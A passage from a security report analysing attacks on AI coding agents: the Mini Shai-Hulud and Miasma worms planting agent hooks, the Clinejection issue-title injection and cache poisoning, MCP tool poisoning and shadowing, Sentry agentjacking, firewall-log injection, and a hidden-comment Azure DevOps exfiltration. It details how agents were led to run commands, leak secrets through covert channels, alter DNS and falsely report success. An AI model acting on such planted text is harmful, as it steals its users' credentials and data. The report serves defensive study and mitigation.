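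Anthropic has not always applied the rule. The hooks that Check Point reported in July 2025 also ran after the user had accepted the prompt, yet Anthropic published a security advisory and fixed the problem by improving the warning. That case was arguably different because the older prompt was misleading, implying that another permission request would follow. The newer prompt doesn't imply this, but it tells the user less about MCP than the version Anthropic introduced as the fix.

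Claude Code displays a second warning, in red and with "No, exit" preselected, when a project's settings try to switch off permission checks. This warning would be redundant if accepting the first prompt were consent to everything. Anthropic answers that the two kinds of setting act on different surfaces and that the extra warning adds a layer of defence. Utevsky argues that the MCP settings are more dangerous because their damage can reach further. His own comparison doesn't quite support this, since it gives both kinds the user's full privileges. The more important difference is that an MCP server runs without the model deciding anything, which alone seems a good reason for a warning at least as strong.

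It is less clear how much a better prompt would help. Gemini CLI's prompt already names the servers, but a server called "linter" looks harmless, and Utevsky did not measure whether Gemini CLI's users refuse more often. Prompts for individual actions can mislead too. In follow-up work, Adversa AI describes an attack where the user approves what looks like an ordinary file copy, but a symbolic link (a file that redirects to another location) sends the copy into the agent's settings. Organisations can avoid relying on prompts by installing a centrally managed settings file, which overrides the project's own and can block its MCP servers. Alex Polyakov, Adversa's chief technology officer, told Help Net Security that he had not often seen this done.

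The consent argument fails most clearly on a CI runner, where the only person who could have agreed set up the workflow before the attacker's pull request existed. Similarly, a developer who trusted a project on their own machine last year did so without seeing the settings that someone else committed this morning.

### Mini Shai-Hulud

Attackers have planted tasks that the VS Code editor runs when a developer opens a folder. OpenSourceMalware's *Mini Shai-Hulud Weaponizes Tasks.JSON Files* traces this method to campaigns aligned with North Korea and active since late 2025. In April 2026, a worm called Mini Shai-Hulud used the same kind of task and added a Claude Code hook.

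The worm belongs to a family that Akamai dates to September 2025. The original stole tokens for publishing to npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, and used them to infect every package the tokens could update. *A Mini Shai-Hulud Has Appeared* (Likhith, 2026) analyses the version that the security firm StepSecurity detected on 29 April. That version began with four packages that developers use to build SAP business software. The attackers published one of them with a stolen npm token. For the other three, they took over an SAP developer's GitHub account and released the packages from a side branch, which worked because npm trusted the whole repository rather than only a protected branch.

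The infection then went through a cycle:

1. A developer or a CI runner installs an infected package. Its installation script downloads a separate program for running JavaScript and uses it to launch the malware. On a developer's machine, the malware moves to the background, so the installation appears normal.
2. The malware collects npm and GitHub tokens, cloud credentials, SSH keys and other secrets. On GitHub's Linux runners, it also reads secrets directly from the memory of the process that runs the job.
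3. It encrypts what it has found and uploads it to a new public repository, usually on the victim's own GitHub account.
4. It uses any suitable npm tokens to publish infected versions of more packages.
5. It uses GitHub tokens to commit a copy of itself to the repositories the victim can change, along with a Claude Code hook and a VS Code task that start it. It fetches up to 50 branches per repository and skips protected ones.
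6. Another developer opens one of these repositories in Claude Code or VS Code. The hook or task starts the malware, which goes back to collecting credentials.

After the first round, the worm can spread without the package. The model isn't involved either, since the harness or the editor starts the program. The commits had a message about updating dependencies and the author name "claude", so many developers would take them for routine work by their own coding agent.

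Claude Code doesn't run hooks until the user trusts the folder, so Likhith's claim that the hook runs before any user interaction is too strong for someone opening the repository for the first time. Hive Security (2026) points out that VS Code's automatic tasks also depend on a trusted folder and on a separate setting. But the people most likely to open an infected repository already work on it, and many will have trusted it before the malicious commit arrived. Codex's fingerprint check addresses this case for hooks by requiring a review of each newly added hook, even in a trusted project.

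OpenSourceMalware puts the first wave at more than 1,000 repositories but doesn't explain how it counted them. Another wave followed in May. According to Akamai, the attackers started it through a misconfigured workflow at TanStack, an open-source JavaScript project, and didn't need a stolen credential to do so. Semgrep's *Children of Shai-Hulud* reports that this wave, too, spread through repository commits and editor hooks, so people could be infected without installing a package.

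### Miasma

The next version, Miasma, appeared on 1 June 2026 in 32 of Red Hat's official npm packages. Tenable's *What the Miasma campaign reveals about the new supply chain threat model* estimates their combined weekly downloads at between 80,000 and 117,000. Within five days, GitHub had disabled 73 repositories in four Microsoft organisations.

On 3 June, the attackers infected another 57 npm packages and also pushed the malware directly into source repositories. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* (2026) examines a commit that added one hidden program and five ways to start it.

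| What the commit changed | When the program starts | Whether a model has to choose to run it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code hook | A session begins in a trusted folder | No |
| Gemini CLI hook | A session begins | No |
| Cursor rule | The agent follows a false setup instruction | Yes |
| VS Code task | A developer opens the folder, if the editor allows automatic tasks | No |
| The project's test command | A person, an agent or a CI runner runs the tests | Only when an agent is running the tests |

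The Cursor rule is an indirect prompt injection, so a well-trained model might refuse it. The test command works like the poisoned test files in CIPR. Using all five made the attackers less dependent on which tool a developer used and how likely its model was to refuse.

The attackers clearly automated the process, because identical commits reached five repositories of one maintainer within 49 seconds. The repository for the stolen credentials appeared about 25 seconds before the first commit. SafeDep searched GitHub for the Claude Code and Gemini CLI hooks and found 123 repositories with both, including one of Microsoft's Azure projects. This is a minimum, because GitHub's code search covers only default branches and skips large files.

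### Why deleting the package did not end the infection

Uninstalling an infected package removes only its files in the folder where npm keeps dependencies. By then, the worm has written its hook and a copy of itself into the project's own files and committed them, so every colleague who pulls the changes receives both. Sonar's *Mini Shai-Hulud targets AI coding agents* reports that the worm also spread within a single machine by searching the disk for other projects with Claude Code or VS Code settings and adding the same hooks there. It also installed background services, one of which checked GitHub for further commands from the attackers.

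Claude Code takes its hooks from the settings of the project it opens, so the location of a malicious hook matters. Singh's *Malicious npm Packages Backdoor Claude Code Sessions* examines five fake packages from a separate campaign, each with a Claude Code hook. Singh writes that the hook runs at every session in the affected project, but the file arrives in the package's own folder. The hook would probably be a lasting threat only if someone copied the file to the project's main folder, a case Singh mentions in the cleanup advice. Mini Shai-Hulud did not depend on this step because it put its hook in the project's settings itself.

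Cleaning a repository's default branch was often not enough either. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm* reports that a second scan on 11 June still found the malware in 86 (70%) of the 123 repositories on the original list. Another 21 were clean, and 16 had been deleted, disabled or made private. The maintainers of MeterSphere's Helm chart had removed the malicious settings from the default branch on 8 June, but the malware was still on three other branches. SafeDep attributes the clean-ups mostly to owners with security teams, although the clean repositories include all five that belonged to the individual maintainer hit in the 49-second sweep.

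The forged commits were also hard to recognise. SafeDep catalogued 808 commits that introduced the malware, and all but three used the real maintainer's name and email address. The attackers backdated them, some as far back as 2013, so that each fitted its branch's history. SafeDep therefore recommends searching every branch for the malicious file and ignoring the commit's author and date.

Stolen credentials can remain valid after a cleanup. The maintainer of the five repositories had replaced his access tokens and rebuilt both of his laptops in May, but in June the attackers used a GitHub token that dated from January. GitHub can hold many tokens under a single authorisation for an app, and revoking one of them leaves the authorisation and the other tokens valid. GitHub's logs record which token the attackers used. How they got it is less certain, but SafeDep thinks the most likely source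 is a compromised package from the TanStack wave, an earlier outbreak.

In August 2026, the worm returned in more than 440 npm packages. OX Security's *Shai-Hulud Outbreak Debrief* (2026) found five repositories with infected Claude Code and VS Code settings still public five days later. One held the source code of an MCP server listed in the official MCP Registry, a public directory of such servers. The server's installable package was clean, so a scan of it would have found nothing. But a developer who opened the linked source code in Claude Code risked starting the malware. Cloning the repository only copies the files, and the malware starts when a tool opens the folder and acts on them. OX Security writes that cloning can be enough to trigger it, but SafeDep's analysis of Miasma contradicts this for the same kind of settings.

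## An issue title that reached the release pipeline

The attackers behind Mini Shai-Hulud needed a stolen token or a misconfigured workflow to put anything into a repository, but anyone with a GitHub account could start an attack on Cline by filing a bug report. Cline is an open-source coding agent with about five million installs.

From 21 December 2025 to 9 February 2026, Cline's maintainers ran a triage job on GitHub Actions, which runs a repository's automated jobs on CI runners. Whenever someone opened an issue, the job started Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 to analyse the issue and reply. Adnan Khan's *Clinejection* (2026) identifies the settings that made this dangerous. Anthropic's GitHub Action normally accepts requests only from people who can write to the repository, but Cline's job accepted them from everyone. The agent had a shell and tools for writing and editing files. The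 job also copied the issue's title into the agent's prompt, among the maintainers' instructions.

### From the title to the publishing tokens

Khan wrote a title that looked like a tool's error message and told the agent to install a helper package before continuing with the issue. The package's address named Cline's repository, but the code came from a fork, a copy under someone else's control. Snyk's *How "Clinejection" Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) explains that GitHub makes a fork's commits available through the original repository's address, even after the owner deletes the fork.

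When Claude ran the install command, it started the package's installation script without having seen it, much as in 0DIN's demonstration. The attacker now controlled the runner, which held little of value. The job's GitHub token could read the code and edit issues but couldn't push changes, and the only other secret was an Anthropic API key.

An attacker could use the build cache to reach a more valuable target. GitHub Actions stores files such as downloaded dependencies so that later jobs can reuse them. Every job on a repository's default branch can read and write the same cache, including jobs that were never set up to use caching. Cline's triage job therefore shared a cache with the job that published a nightly test version of Cline.

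In cache poisoning, an attacker plants files in a cache for a more privileged job to load. The triage job could not overwrite or delete existing entries, but GitHub removes the least recently used entries once a cache exceeds 10 GB. An attacker can therefore fill the cache with junk until the genuine entries are removed, then save hostile files under the same names. Since November 2025, GitHub has removed the excess immediately instead of once every 24 hours, so an attacker can finish within a single run of the triage job. The next nightly release would load the planted files and run the attacker's code.

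The nightly job held publishing tokens for npm and for two marketplaces that distribute editor extensions, the VS Code Marketplace and Open VSX. These tokens could also publish Cline's production releases, because the marketplaces tie a token to a publisher, npm ties it to a package, and Cline used the same publisher and package for nightly and production releases. Cline later told Khan that its production releases required a maintainer's approval, but someone who holds a token can publish directly to the registry without that approval.

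### What the agent added

Only the first step of the attack needed a language model. Cache poisoning and tokens with excessive permissions are older weaknesses. Snyk points to a similar attack on the Ultralytics project in December 2024, when attackers used a misconfigured workflow to publish malicious Python packages.

The account that probably attacked Cline had attacked a test repository belonging to the software company New Relic the day before, according to Bargury's *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026). That repository's workflow inserted branch names into shell commands, so the attacker put a command in a branch name. This is an ordinary injection flaw that programmers can fix completely, like SQL injection. In Cline's workflow, by contrast, the agent read the issue title and wrote the shell command itself, so the workflow did not pass the title to a shell.

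Cline's account, Rizwan's *Post-mortem* (2026), concludes that giving a model a shell while it processes untrusted text is equivalent to giving every GitHub user a shell. This slightly overstates the risk because a model can refuse, but Claude ran Khan's command in every test, and an attacker whose issue title fails can open another issue. The attack also gives reviewers less to examine than TrustFall's version for CI runners, which needs a pull request containing a settings file.

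### A report without an answer and a token left active

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 January | Khan reports the flaw privately through GitHub and by email |
| 8 January to 7 February | Khan tries three more times to reach Cline and gets no substantive reply |
| 9 February | Khan publishes his findings, and Cline removes the vulnerable jobs within 30 minutes |
| 10 February | An anonymous sender tells Khan that stolen npm and Open VSX credentials still work |
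| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has replaced every publishing credential |
| 17 February | Someone uses the old npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool |

Cline had deleted the wrong npm token. Its staff checked npm's management page for organisations, which listed no active tokens, but that page did not show the exposed token. Rizwan says Cline now tests whether the old credential itself still works.

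He also says that Cline had properly replaced the Open VSX token on 9 February, which conflicts with the anonymous email sent the next day. Neither Khan nor Rizwan resolves this conflict. Cline matched every extension released during the period to an authorised run of its release jobs, so there is no sign that anyone used that token.

The unauthorised package, cline@2.3.0, appeared at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time. Its only functional change was an added installation script that installed OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands, access files and browse the web. The Cline program itself was identical to the previous release. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m., about eight hours later, then marked 2.3.0 as deprecated and revoked the right token.

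Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* cites StepSecurity's estimate of roughly 4,000 downloads in that time. This is plausible, because the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* quotes about 90,000 downloads in a normal week, or about 4,300 in eight hours. Some of the estimated 4,000 downloads probably came from automated builds, so fewer than 4,000 developers may have been affected.

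Rizwan stresses that OpenClaw is legitimate software and that no user received malicious code. The official advisory rates the incident as low severity, which fits the harm that occurred. Bargury argues that it was as severe as such an incident can be. That assessment better fits the access involved, because the same token could have been used to publish a program that stole every user's credentials.

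### What is known about the attacker

Khan tested only the first part of the chain, using his own API key on a mirror (a separate copy) of Cline's repository. He worked out the rest from Cline's settings and his earlier research on cache poisoning. He says he did no overt testing on Cline's own repository.

In a public archive of GitHub activity, Bargury found that someone else had opened an issue on Cline's repository on 28 January, using an account called "glthub-actions", with an "l" in place of the first "i". The issue's title closely copied one of Khan's test titles and pointed to a package in the account's own fork. The package's installation script would download and run another script. About five minutes later, the account closed the issue and changed its title to "user error". Between 31 January and 3 February, Cline's nightly release jobs failed in a way characteristic of Cacheract,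 a cache-poisoning tool that Khan had published as part of earlier research.

These events and the use of the exposed npm token are well documented, but the connection between them is an inference. None of Khan, Bargury and Rizwan presents a log showing the triage agent acting on the title or the npm token leaving the nightly job. Bargury has "high confidence" that the same account stole the credentials and published the package. Khan calls the triage job the most obvious route but leaves open whether the attacker used it. Khan's caution seems better justified, although the sequence of events makes Bargury's version likely.

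Bargury also thinks the attacker found the idea in Khan's public mirror, which had displayed the test titles since 2 January. The similar wording supports this. If so, the attacker probably had the token before Khan's article appeared, and the article would not have caused the theft, although the mirror may have helped. In Snyk's summary, an unknown actor exploited the flaw eight days after disclosure, but that would be when the attacker used the token, not when they stole it. The motive is unknown. Bargury suspects a bug-bounty hunter because New Relic had set up its repository for such people and the published package did little harm.

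### The same design at Anthropic

Before Khan's disclosure, the security company Aikido had warned about workflows that insert outsiders' text into an agent's prompt. But keeping the issue title out of the prompt would not have protected Cline, as RyotaK (2026) showed in *Poisoning Claude Code*. Anthropic's own triage job gave the agent only the issue's number, and the agent fetched the text with a tool. RyotaK could still hijack the agent with an issue description that looked like a read error and included commands for retrying.

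RyotaK reached the agent through a gap in the permission check. Anthropic's action accepted any GitHub App, on the assumption that a repository's owner had installed it, but anyone can create an app and use it to open an issue on a public repository. The hijacked agent read the runner's environment variables, where jobs often keep secrets, and copied them into the issue. The variables included credentials that an attacker could exchange for a token with write access to the code. The action's own repository ran a similar job, so an attacker could have altered the software that other projects used to run Claude Code. RyotaK reported the gap on 12 January 2026, and Anthropic closed it four days later.

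Anthropic's example triage workflow also had the setting that opened Cline's job to everyone, and many projects copied it. Anthropic's documentation called the setting risky but suggested that it could suit jobs with permission only to write to issues. RyotaK found that even this permission could lead to control of the repository:

1. The attacker hijacks the triage job and obtains its token for editing issues.
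2. A trusted user opens an issue that asks Claude for help, which starts a second job with more privileges.
3. The attacker edits the issue before the second agent reads it, so the agent treats the attacker's text as the trusted user's request.

Anthropic has changed the job to ignore issues and comments edited after it was triggered. It also stopped publishing a summary of each run by default and removed secrets from the environment of programs that Claude Code starts. RyotaK still advises against opening these jobs to everyone, and reports finding about 50 separate ways around Claude Code's permission system.

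### Comment and Control

In April 2026, Aonan Guan and researchers at Johns Hopkins University described attacks they call "Comment and Control", after "command and control", the channel that attackers use to direct compromised machines. According to Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*, the attacks worked on Claude Code Security Review, Gemini CLI Action and GitHub Copilot Agent. The attacker puts instructions in an issue, a comment or the title of a pull request. The stolen credentials also leave through GitHub, so the attacker needs no server. In a post reproduced in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), Guan writes that the attacks work because these three agents, like many others, read outsiders' text as part of their task and can use tools in the same run.

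SecurityWeek reports that a crafted pull request title made Claude Code run commands and present the credentials it found as a security finding. A press report copied by ThreatCluster says that a forged "trusted content" section overrode Gemini's safety instructions and led the agent to publish its API key. Google paid a $1,337 bounty. GitHub had given Copilot three further protections, which filtered secrets out of the environment, scanned for leaked secrets and restricted network access, but Guan says he bypassed all of them.

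### Safe decisions that later steps made unsafe

At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security presented attacks on workflows that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI ran on their own repositories. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), he argues that the underlying flaw was that one part of the harness judged something safe and a later part relied on that judgement when it no longer held. He argues that prompt injection was only the delivery mechanism.

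Notes on the talk, titled *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, describe three attacks on Claude Code over about three months, each after Anthropic had fixed the last. At first, Anthropic's action pre-approved certain Git commands, and 23 checks looked for other commands hidden inside them. Meged used a legitimate Git option that names a program to run. The checks treated the name as harmless text, so Git ran the program and the job's secrets leaked.

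Anthropic then removed most shell access, but Claude Code still automatically approved more than 40 commands that only read files. A separate list was supposed to keep such commands inside the project folder, but it omitted several. Meged used one of the omitted commands to read secrets elsewhere on the runner, and the job's public summary displayed the result. Anthropic had initially told him that reading files this way was outside its threat model, and its fix closed the public summary but still let the commands read those files.

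Meged's third attack used a different way to get a secret out. Claude Code could fetch pages from about 98 approved sites without asking, including Hugging Face, where anyone can publish a model and see its download count. Meged published 64 repositories there, one for each character the secret might contain. The agent fetched the repository for each character of the secret in turn, and Meged could read the secret from the changes in the download counts. No data went to a server that Meged controlled. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、Google、OpenAIのコーディングエージェントに重大な脆弱性 認証情報窃取などの恐れ* (2026) lists CVE-2026-54316 as a Claude Code flaw that exposes API keys through an outside service, a description that matches this attack.

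Google's triage agent ran on every new issue and approved all its own tool calls. Google started it in a process without the job's secrets, but the agent could read them from the parent process. A list of permitted commands should have prevented this, but Gemini CLI did not enforce the list when commands ran. An attacker could have gained write access to Gemini CLI's source code. Google gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.0. It also changed how Gemini CLI decides what to trust when no person is present, according to *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026).

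OpenAI's workflow used two Codex runs that shared a folder. The first run read an untrusted issue and classified it. Ordinary code checked the classification, and the second run, which held a GitHub token, applied the label. Meged's issue made the first run write an AGENTS.md file in the shared folder, which the second run loaded as project guidance. The check passed because the classification was valid, and nothing examined the new file. The notes on the talk describe the first run as having no tools, yet it could evidently write files. Mynavi News attributes this to a mistake in the rules that should have made AGENTS.md read-only.

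OpenAI put the two runs in separate jobs with separate copies of the repository and made the sandbox read-only. The notes add that AGENTS.md is now a protected file. Underhill mentions only that OpenAI documented the file as untrusted input, and reports the researchers' warning that other organisations with similar workflows may still be vulnerable. They should separate their own runs and not rely on OpenAI's fix.

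Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, reports that the vendors have patched all these vulnerabilities. Meged's explanation fits the Codex case best, because each step worked as intended and the danger came from the shared folder. The Git attack looks more like a conventional validation error. In both cases, the harness had to block an action that the model would not refuse.

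### Redesigning the triage job

Cline had limited the triage job's GitHub token, which stopped an attacker from pushing code directly but did not protect the release. Several other changes would have stopped the attack.

| Change | What it would have stopped | What would remain exposed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept issues only from people with write access | An outsider's title could not start the agent | Any flaw in the access check | The job would ignore most bug reports from users |
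| Remove the shell and the tools for writing files | The agent could not install the attacker's package | Secrets the agent can read, if it can also post or fetch pages | The agent could not run tests or reproduce bugs |
| Stop the release job from using the cache | Code on the triage runner could not reach the release job this way | The API key and the token for editing issues | Each release would take a few minutes longer |
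| Publish nightly versions under a separate identity and package name | The nightly tokens could not publish normal releases | People who install nightly versions | Cline would maintain more accounts, and nightly users would have to switch |
| Replace the long-lived npm token with credentials issued for each run | An npm token stolen earlier would not have worked on 17 February | A release during which hostile code is running | npm releases would depend on GitHub Actions |

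Removing the cache from the release job is the most worthwhile fix, because it takes only minutes and doesn't depend on the model or the harness resisting an attack. The fix has to be in the release job because GitHub gives every job on the default branch access to the cache. Cline has made this change, and it has also switched npm publishing to credentials issued for each run and removed the triage agent.

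A project that wants to keep automatic triage could split it into two jobs on separate runners. The first would send the issue's text to a model and ask for one label from a fixed list. The model would have no tools, so it could not run a command or read the API key, which only the program calling it would need. The second job, which would not use a model, would receive only the label, reject it if it is not on the list, and otherwise apply it to the issue with a GitHub token. The two triage jobs would not share a folder, and the release job would not load anything from the cache.

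An attacker could still get an issue mislabelled or run up the project's bill by opening many issues, so the API key would need a spending limit. The bigger drawback is that the model could not search the code for a cause, look for duplicate reports or write a reply to the user. Cline had set up its agent to give a first response, and this design would leave that work to the maintainers.

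## Instructions hidden in tools, plugins and tool results

Developers can expose an agent to outsiders by connecting tools to it, even if they would never choose to run it on strangers' bug reports, as Cline's maintainers did. Each MCP server supplies descriptions of its tools, and the tools return data that other people may have written. Users also install skills and plugins (packages that can combine skills with MCP servers). The attacks differ in which of these an outsider has to control.

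| What the attacker controls | When it takes effect | Whether the attacker has to persuade the model |
|---|---|---|
| A tool's description | Once the harness loads the tool | Yes |
| Data that a legitimate tool returns | When the agent calls the tool | Yes |
| A skill or plugin that the user installs | When the agent loads its instructions, or when the harness starts a program it contains | Only if the attack relies on instructions |

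### Tool descriptions

The author of an MCP server writes a description of each tool for the model, covering what the tool does, when to use it and what to put in each field. The harness gives the model the descriptions of all connected tools together. Nothing restricts a description to its own tool, so one tool's description can contain rules for using another.

The name for this attack, tool poisoning, comes from Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025), which describes two experiments with the coding agent Cursor. In the first, the researchers connected Cursor to a server whose only tool added two numbers. The tool also had a text field and, according to its description, would fail unless this field contained the user's MCP configuration and private SSH key. The description also included an instruction to distract the user by explaining arithmetic. When the user asked for an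 addition, Cursor read both files and sent their contents to the server. It had asked the user to confirm the tool call, but the dialog hid the part of the input that contained the key.

For the second experiment, the researchers connected a trusted server that could send email. They then changed the adding tool's description, claiming that, for technical reasons, all email had to go to a certain address, which would forward it to the real recipient. Cursor sent the user's emails to the attacker, even when the user had named someone else. In this attack, which Invariant Labs calls shadowing, the agent never has to call the attacker's tool, because the tool's description alone changes how the agent uses the trusted one.

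Shadowing is the more important of the two results. A local MCP server runs with the user's privileges, as in TrustFall, where project settings started one, so its author could steal an SSH key without involving a model. A poisoned description adds to what the attacker can do when the server is remote and cannot reach the user's files, or when the target is an account that only another server can use.

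A server can change a tool's description after the user approves it, so approving a tool once isn't enough. Invariant Labs calls this a rug pull. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flags MCP Tool Descriptions as Hidden AI Agent Attack Path* reports a later warning about the same weakness: a tool's name and visible summary can stay the same while the text that guides the agent changes. Invariant Labs recommends that agents store a hash of each description and check the description against it before using the tool. This resembles Codex's review of hooks and has a similar limit, since it catches a changed description but not one that was hostile from the start.

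Invariant Labs also claims that shadowing combined with a rug pull can manipulate an agent "almost without detection". In its own email experiment, however, the attacker's address was in the recipient field of the tool call, although Cursor's messages to the user never mentioned it. A confirmation dialog that displayed every field would have revealed the address to a user who read it.

These experiments show that Cursor could be manipulated by a poisoned tool description in April 2025, but they don't measure how often this happens. The MCPTox benchmark tests the attack on 45 real MCP servers, which is closer to normal use than a tool for adding numbers. SkillSafe's *MCP Tool Poisoning* cites a January 2026 paper in which an automated version of the attack succeeded up to 84.2% of the time across 12 agents. That figure is the attacker's best result, not an average, and developers have since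 released many newer models, so it is not a reliable estimate of the current rate.

### Agentjacking

A tool with an accurate description can still return text written by a stranger. In June 2026, the security company Tenet used Sentry, a service that collects errors from running applications, to take control of coding agents, a technique Tenet called agentjacking.

Many of the errors Sentry collects happen in website visitors' browsers, so the site's code contains a key, called a DSN, that lets any browser send Sentry a report. The key is public by design and gives no access to existing reports. But anyone who copies it can submit an invented error and choose most of its contents, including the message and technical details.

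Tenet submitted an error report with headings, a code block and a section that looked like Sentry's own advice on fixing the problem, which included a command. When a developer asked an agent to fix the project's unresolved Sentry errors, the agent fetched the report through Sentry's MCP server and ran the command in its shell. The command downloaded a package that Tenet had published on npm and ran it with the developer's privileges. The package checked which credentials, cloud settings and private repositories an attacker could have reached.

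0DIN's demonstration also relied on an agent following the fix suggested in an error message, but the developer first had to clone a hostile repository. Here the developer is working on their own code, and the attacker needs no access to it. The attack also combines two tools that a security review would probably approve if it considered each one separately. Sentry's server only retrieves reports, and the shell only runs the agent's commands.

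Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) lists 2,388 exposed organisations and more than 100 agents that acted on planted errors. According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, the attack worked on Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, with a success rate of 85% in controlled tests. These numbers measure different things:

- The 2,388 organisations had Sentry keys that accepted planted reports. An attack also requires a developer there to connect an agent to Sentry, let it run commands and ask it about the errors.
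- The 85% probably measures how often an agent obeyed a planted report that it had read. It doesn't measure how often an agent in ordinary use would come across one.
- The 100 or so agents are the best evidence that the attack works outside a laboratory. Tenet Security describes this as controlled testing but also reports that agents ran its code at organisations ranging from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers. Its summary doesn't make clear whether those organisations had agreed to take part.

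### Whether anything could have stopped it

Tenet argues that existing security products miss the attack because the developer has allowed every step, which it calls the "Authorised Intent Chain" (Vaughan 2026, *Agentjacking*). The argument is persuasive for firewalls and password checks, since the attacker doesn't break in or steal a password first. But Tenet's claim that nothing catches the attack is too strong. A permission prompt would show the command before it ran, and a sandbox without network access would prevent the download. If the machine held no valuable credentials, the attacker could steal little of value.

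Agents ran the command even when detailed system prompts and skills told them to ignore untrusted data, according to a Tenet finding quoted by the news site Forkast. The security policy that Day's team put in AGENTS.md was more successful, perhaps because it named a specific action, running scripts found in the repository. A model can apply such a rule without working out where a piece of text came from, but to follow a general rule about untrusted data, it first has to recognise that a Sentry report the user has just asked it to read may contain text written by a stranger.

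Sentry's position is known only through Tenet. According to Forkast, Sentry acknowledged the findings on 3 June, the day it received them, but declined to fix the underlying problem, calling it "technically not defensible". It did add a filter that blocks one string. Vaughan reports that Sentry left the fix to the companies that develop models and agents. Vaughan considers this honest because Sentry has to accept arbitrary text from browsers it doesn't control.

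That defence is sound for the part of Sentry that receives reports. Real error messages can contain almost anything, including commands, and an attacker can get past a filter for one string by changing a few characters. The defence is weaker for the MCP server, which passes the reports on to agents. The server could remove headings and other formatting from the fields an outsider can write, so that a fake resolution would no longer look like Sentry's own advice. The experiments by Ye and colleagues suggest this might help, since models identify the speaker largely by style, but it wouldn't stop an agent from following a plainly worded command.

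### Other services that carry planted text

At the DEF CON conference in August 2026, Tenet presented similar attacks through other services under the name Ghostjacking. One of them used Cloudflare's firewall, which copies each request it blocks word for word into a log. An attacker can send a request containing instructions, expecting the firewall to block it. When an analyst later asks an agent to review the blocked requests, the agent reads the instructions, changes the company's DNS records so that its web traffic and email go to the attacker, and reports the problem as solved.

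Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* reports that this attack worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code in the setup that Cloudflare recommends. If Tenet made only ten attempts, the 95% interval for the success rate would be about 60% to 98%. The article also states that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable. This appears to be based on how many of them use the products, with 42% using Cloudflare and 48% using Datadog, a monitoring service that Tenet attacked through another public key. But a company that uses Cloudflare is exposed to the DNS attack only if it also has an agent that reads the logs and can change its DNS records.

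Tenet's new attack on Sentry shows why labelling outsiders' text is difficult. Seer, Sentry's AI system for analysing errors, read a fake report and presented the attacker's fix as part of its own analysis, which the coding agent then accepted. By then, the dangerous text did come from Sentry. A label on the original report would have helped only if Sentry had also attached it to everything Seer wrote after reading that report.

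### The reviewer's permissions

In July 2026, the security company Manifold described an attack that used data returned by a tool to reach confidential documents, without running a hostile program. The attack involved Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for hosting code, running builds and keeping project documentation. Microsoft's official MCP server lets an agent use Azure DevOps with all the permissions of the agent's user.

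The attacker hides instructions in an HTML comment in a pull request's description. The website doesn't display such comments, so the reviewer sees nothing unusual, but the MCP server passes the full description, including the comment, to the reviewer's agent.

The Hacker News' *Microsoft Azure DevOps MCP Flaw Lets Hidden PR Comments Hijack AI Review* (2026) describes Manifold's demonstration. The attacker could contribute to one project but had no access to a second, while the reviewer had access to both. When the reviewer asked the agent to review the pull request, the agent started a build job in the second project and read a confidential wiki page. It then posted the page as a comment on the pull request, where the attacker could read it. Manifold got the same result with Copilot CLI and Claude Code.

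The attack required an agent that could use its tools without asking permission, and Manifold had configured the agents that way. If the agent had asked, the reviewer could have noticed that a simple review was starting a job in an unrelated project. Teams that run reviews automatically don't have this protection, because nobody is there to answer the prompts.

Microsoft had already added a partial defence, called spotlighting, to the server. Spotlighting surrounds outsiders' text with markers so that the model can more easily treat it as information rather than instructions. The server did this for wiki pages and build logs, but the tool that returned pull requests omitted the markers. The Hacker News found the same gap in the source code on 21 July. Microsoft has acknowledged the report, and the researchers say that spotlighting makes attacks harder but does not eliminate them (Underhill,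 2026, *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*).

The markers on the wiki page did not keep it confidential. They can discourage an agent from obeying instructions on the page, but here the instructions came from elsewhere and the attacker wanted to steal the page itself. Adding markers one tool at a time also made it possible for the server's developers to overlook the pull request tool. Marking all returned text by default would have covered it.

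Hiding the instructions made the attack harder for the reviewer to notice, but it wasn't necessary for the attack to work on the agent. If the server removed HTML comments, an attacker could put the same text in the visible part of a long description. A reviewer who has asked an agent to read the description may not read it closely themselves.

### The confused deputy

David C called language models "inherently confusable", referring to an older problem known as the confused deputy, which Manifold's attack illustrates. In this kind of attack, someone who lacks permission to do something gets a program that legitimately has permission to do it for them. The traditional example is a compiler that can write to a company's billing file, which ordinary users can't change. A user asks the compiler to save its output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrites the company's records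 because it doesn't check whether the user has permission to write to that file.

In Azure DevOps, the agent is the deputy. It uses the reviewer's access to read the second project's wiki for a contributor who lacks that access. This doesn't break the permission system, since the reviewer's account is allowed to make every request the agent sends. Manifold expects the reviewer to usually have more access than the pull request's author, because reviewers are often more senior.

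The email experiment fits the same description. Cursor had the user's permission to send email and used it on behalf of whoever wrote the adding tool. In agentjacking, the description fits only one step, where the agent uses its permission to run commands on behalf of the sender of the error report, who has no such permission. After that, the attacker's package uses the developer's privileges directly, without the agent. Sentry's MCP server isn't a confused deputy, because it returns error reports to a developer who is entitled to read them.

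A programmer can fix the compiler by making it check that the user is allowed to write to a file before it does so. This fix is hard to apply to a coding agent, because the agent would have to trace each action to whoever requested it. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about prompt injection, argues that language models are extremely vulnerable to confused deputy attacks because they follow convincing text from any source. Having the harness check each tool call doesn't solve this, because the call doesn't show whether the reviewer's request or the contributor's description prompted it.

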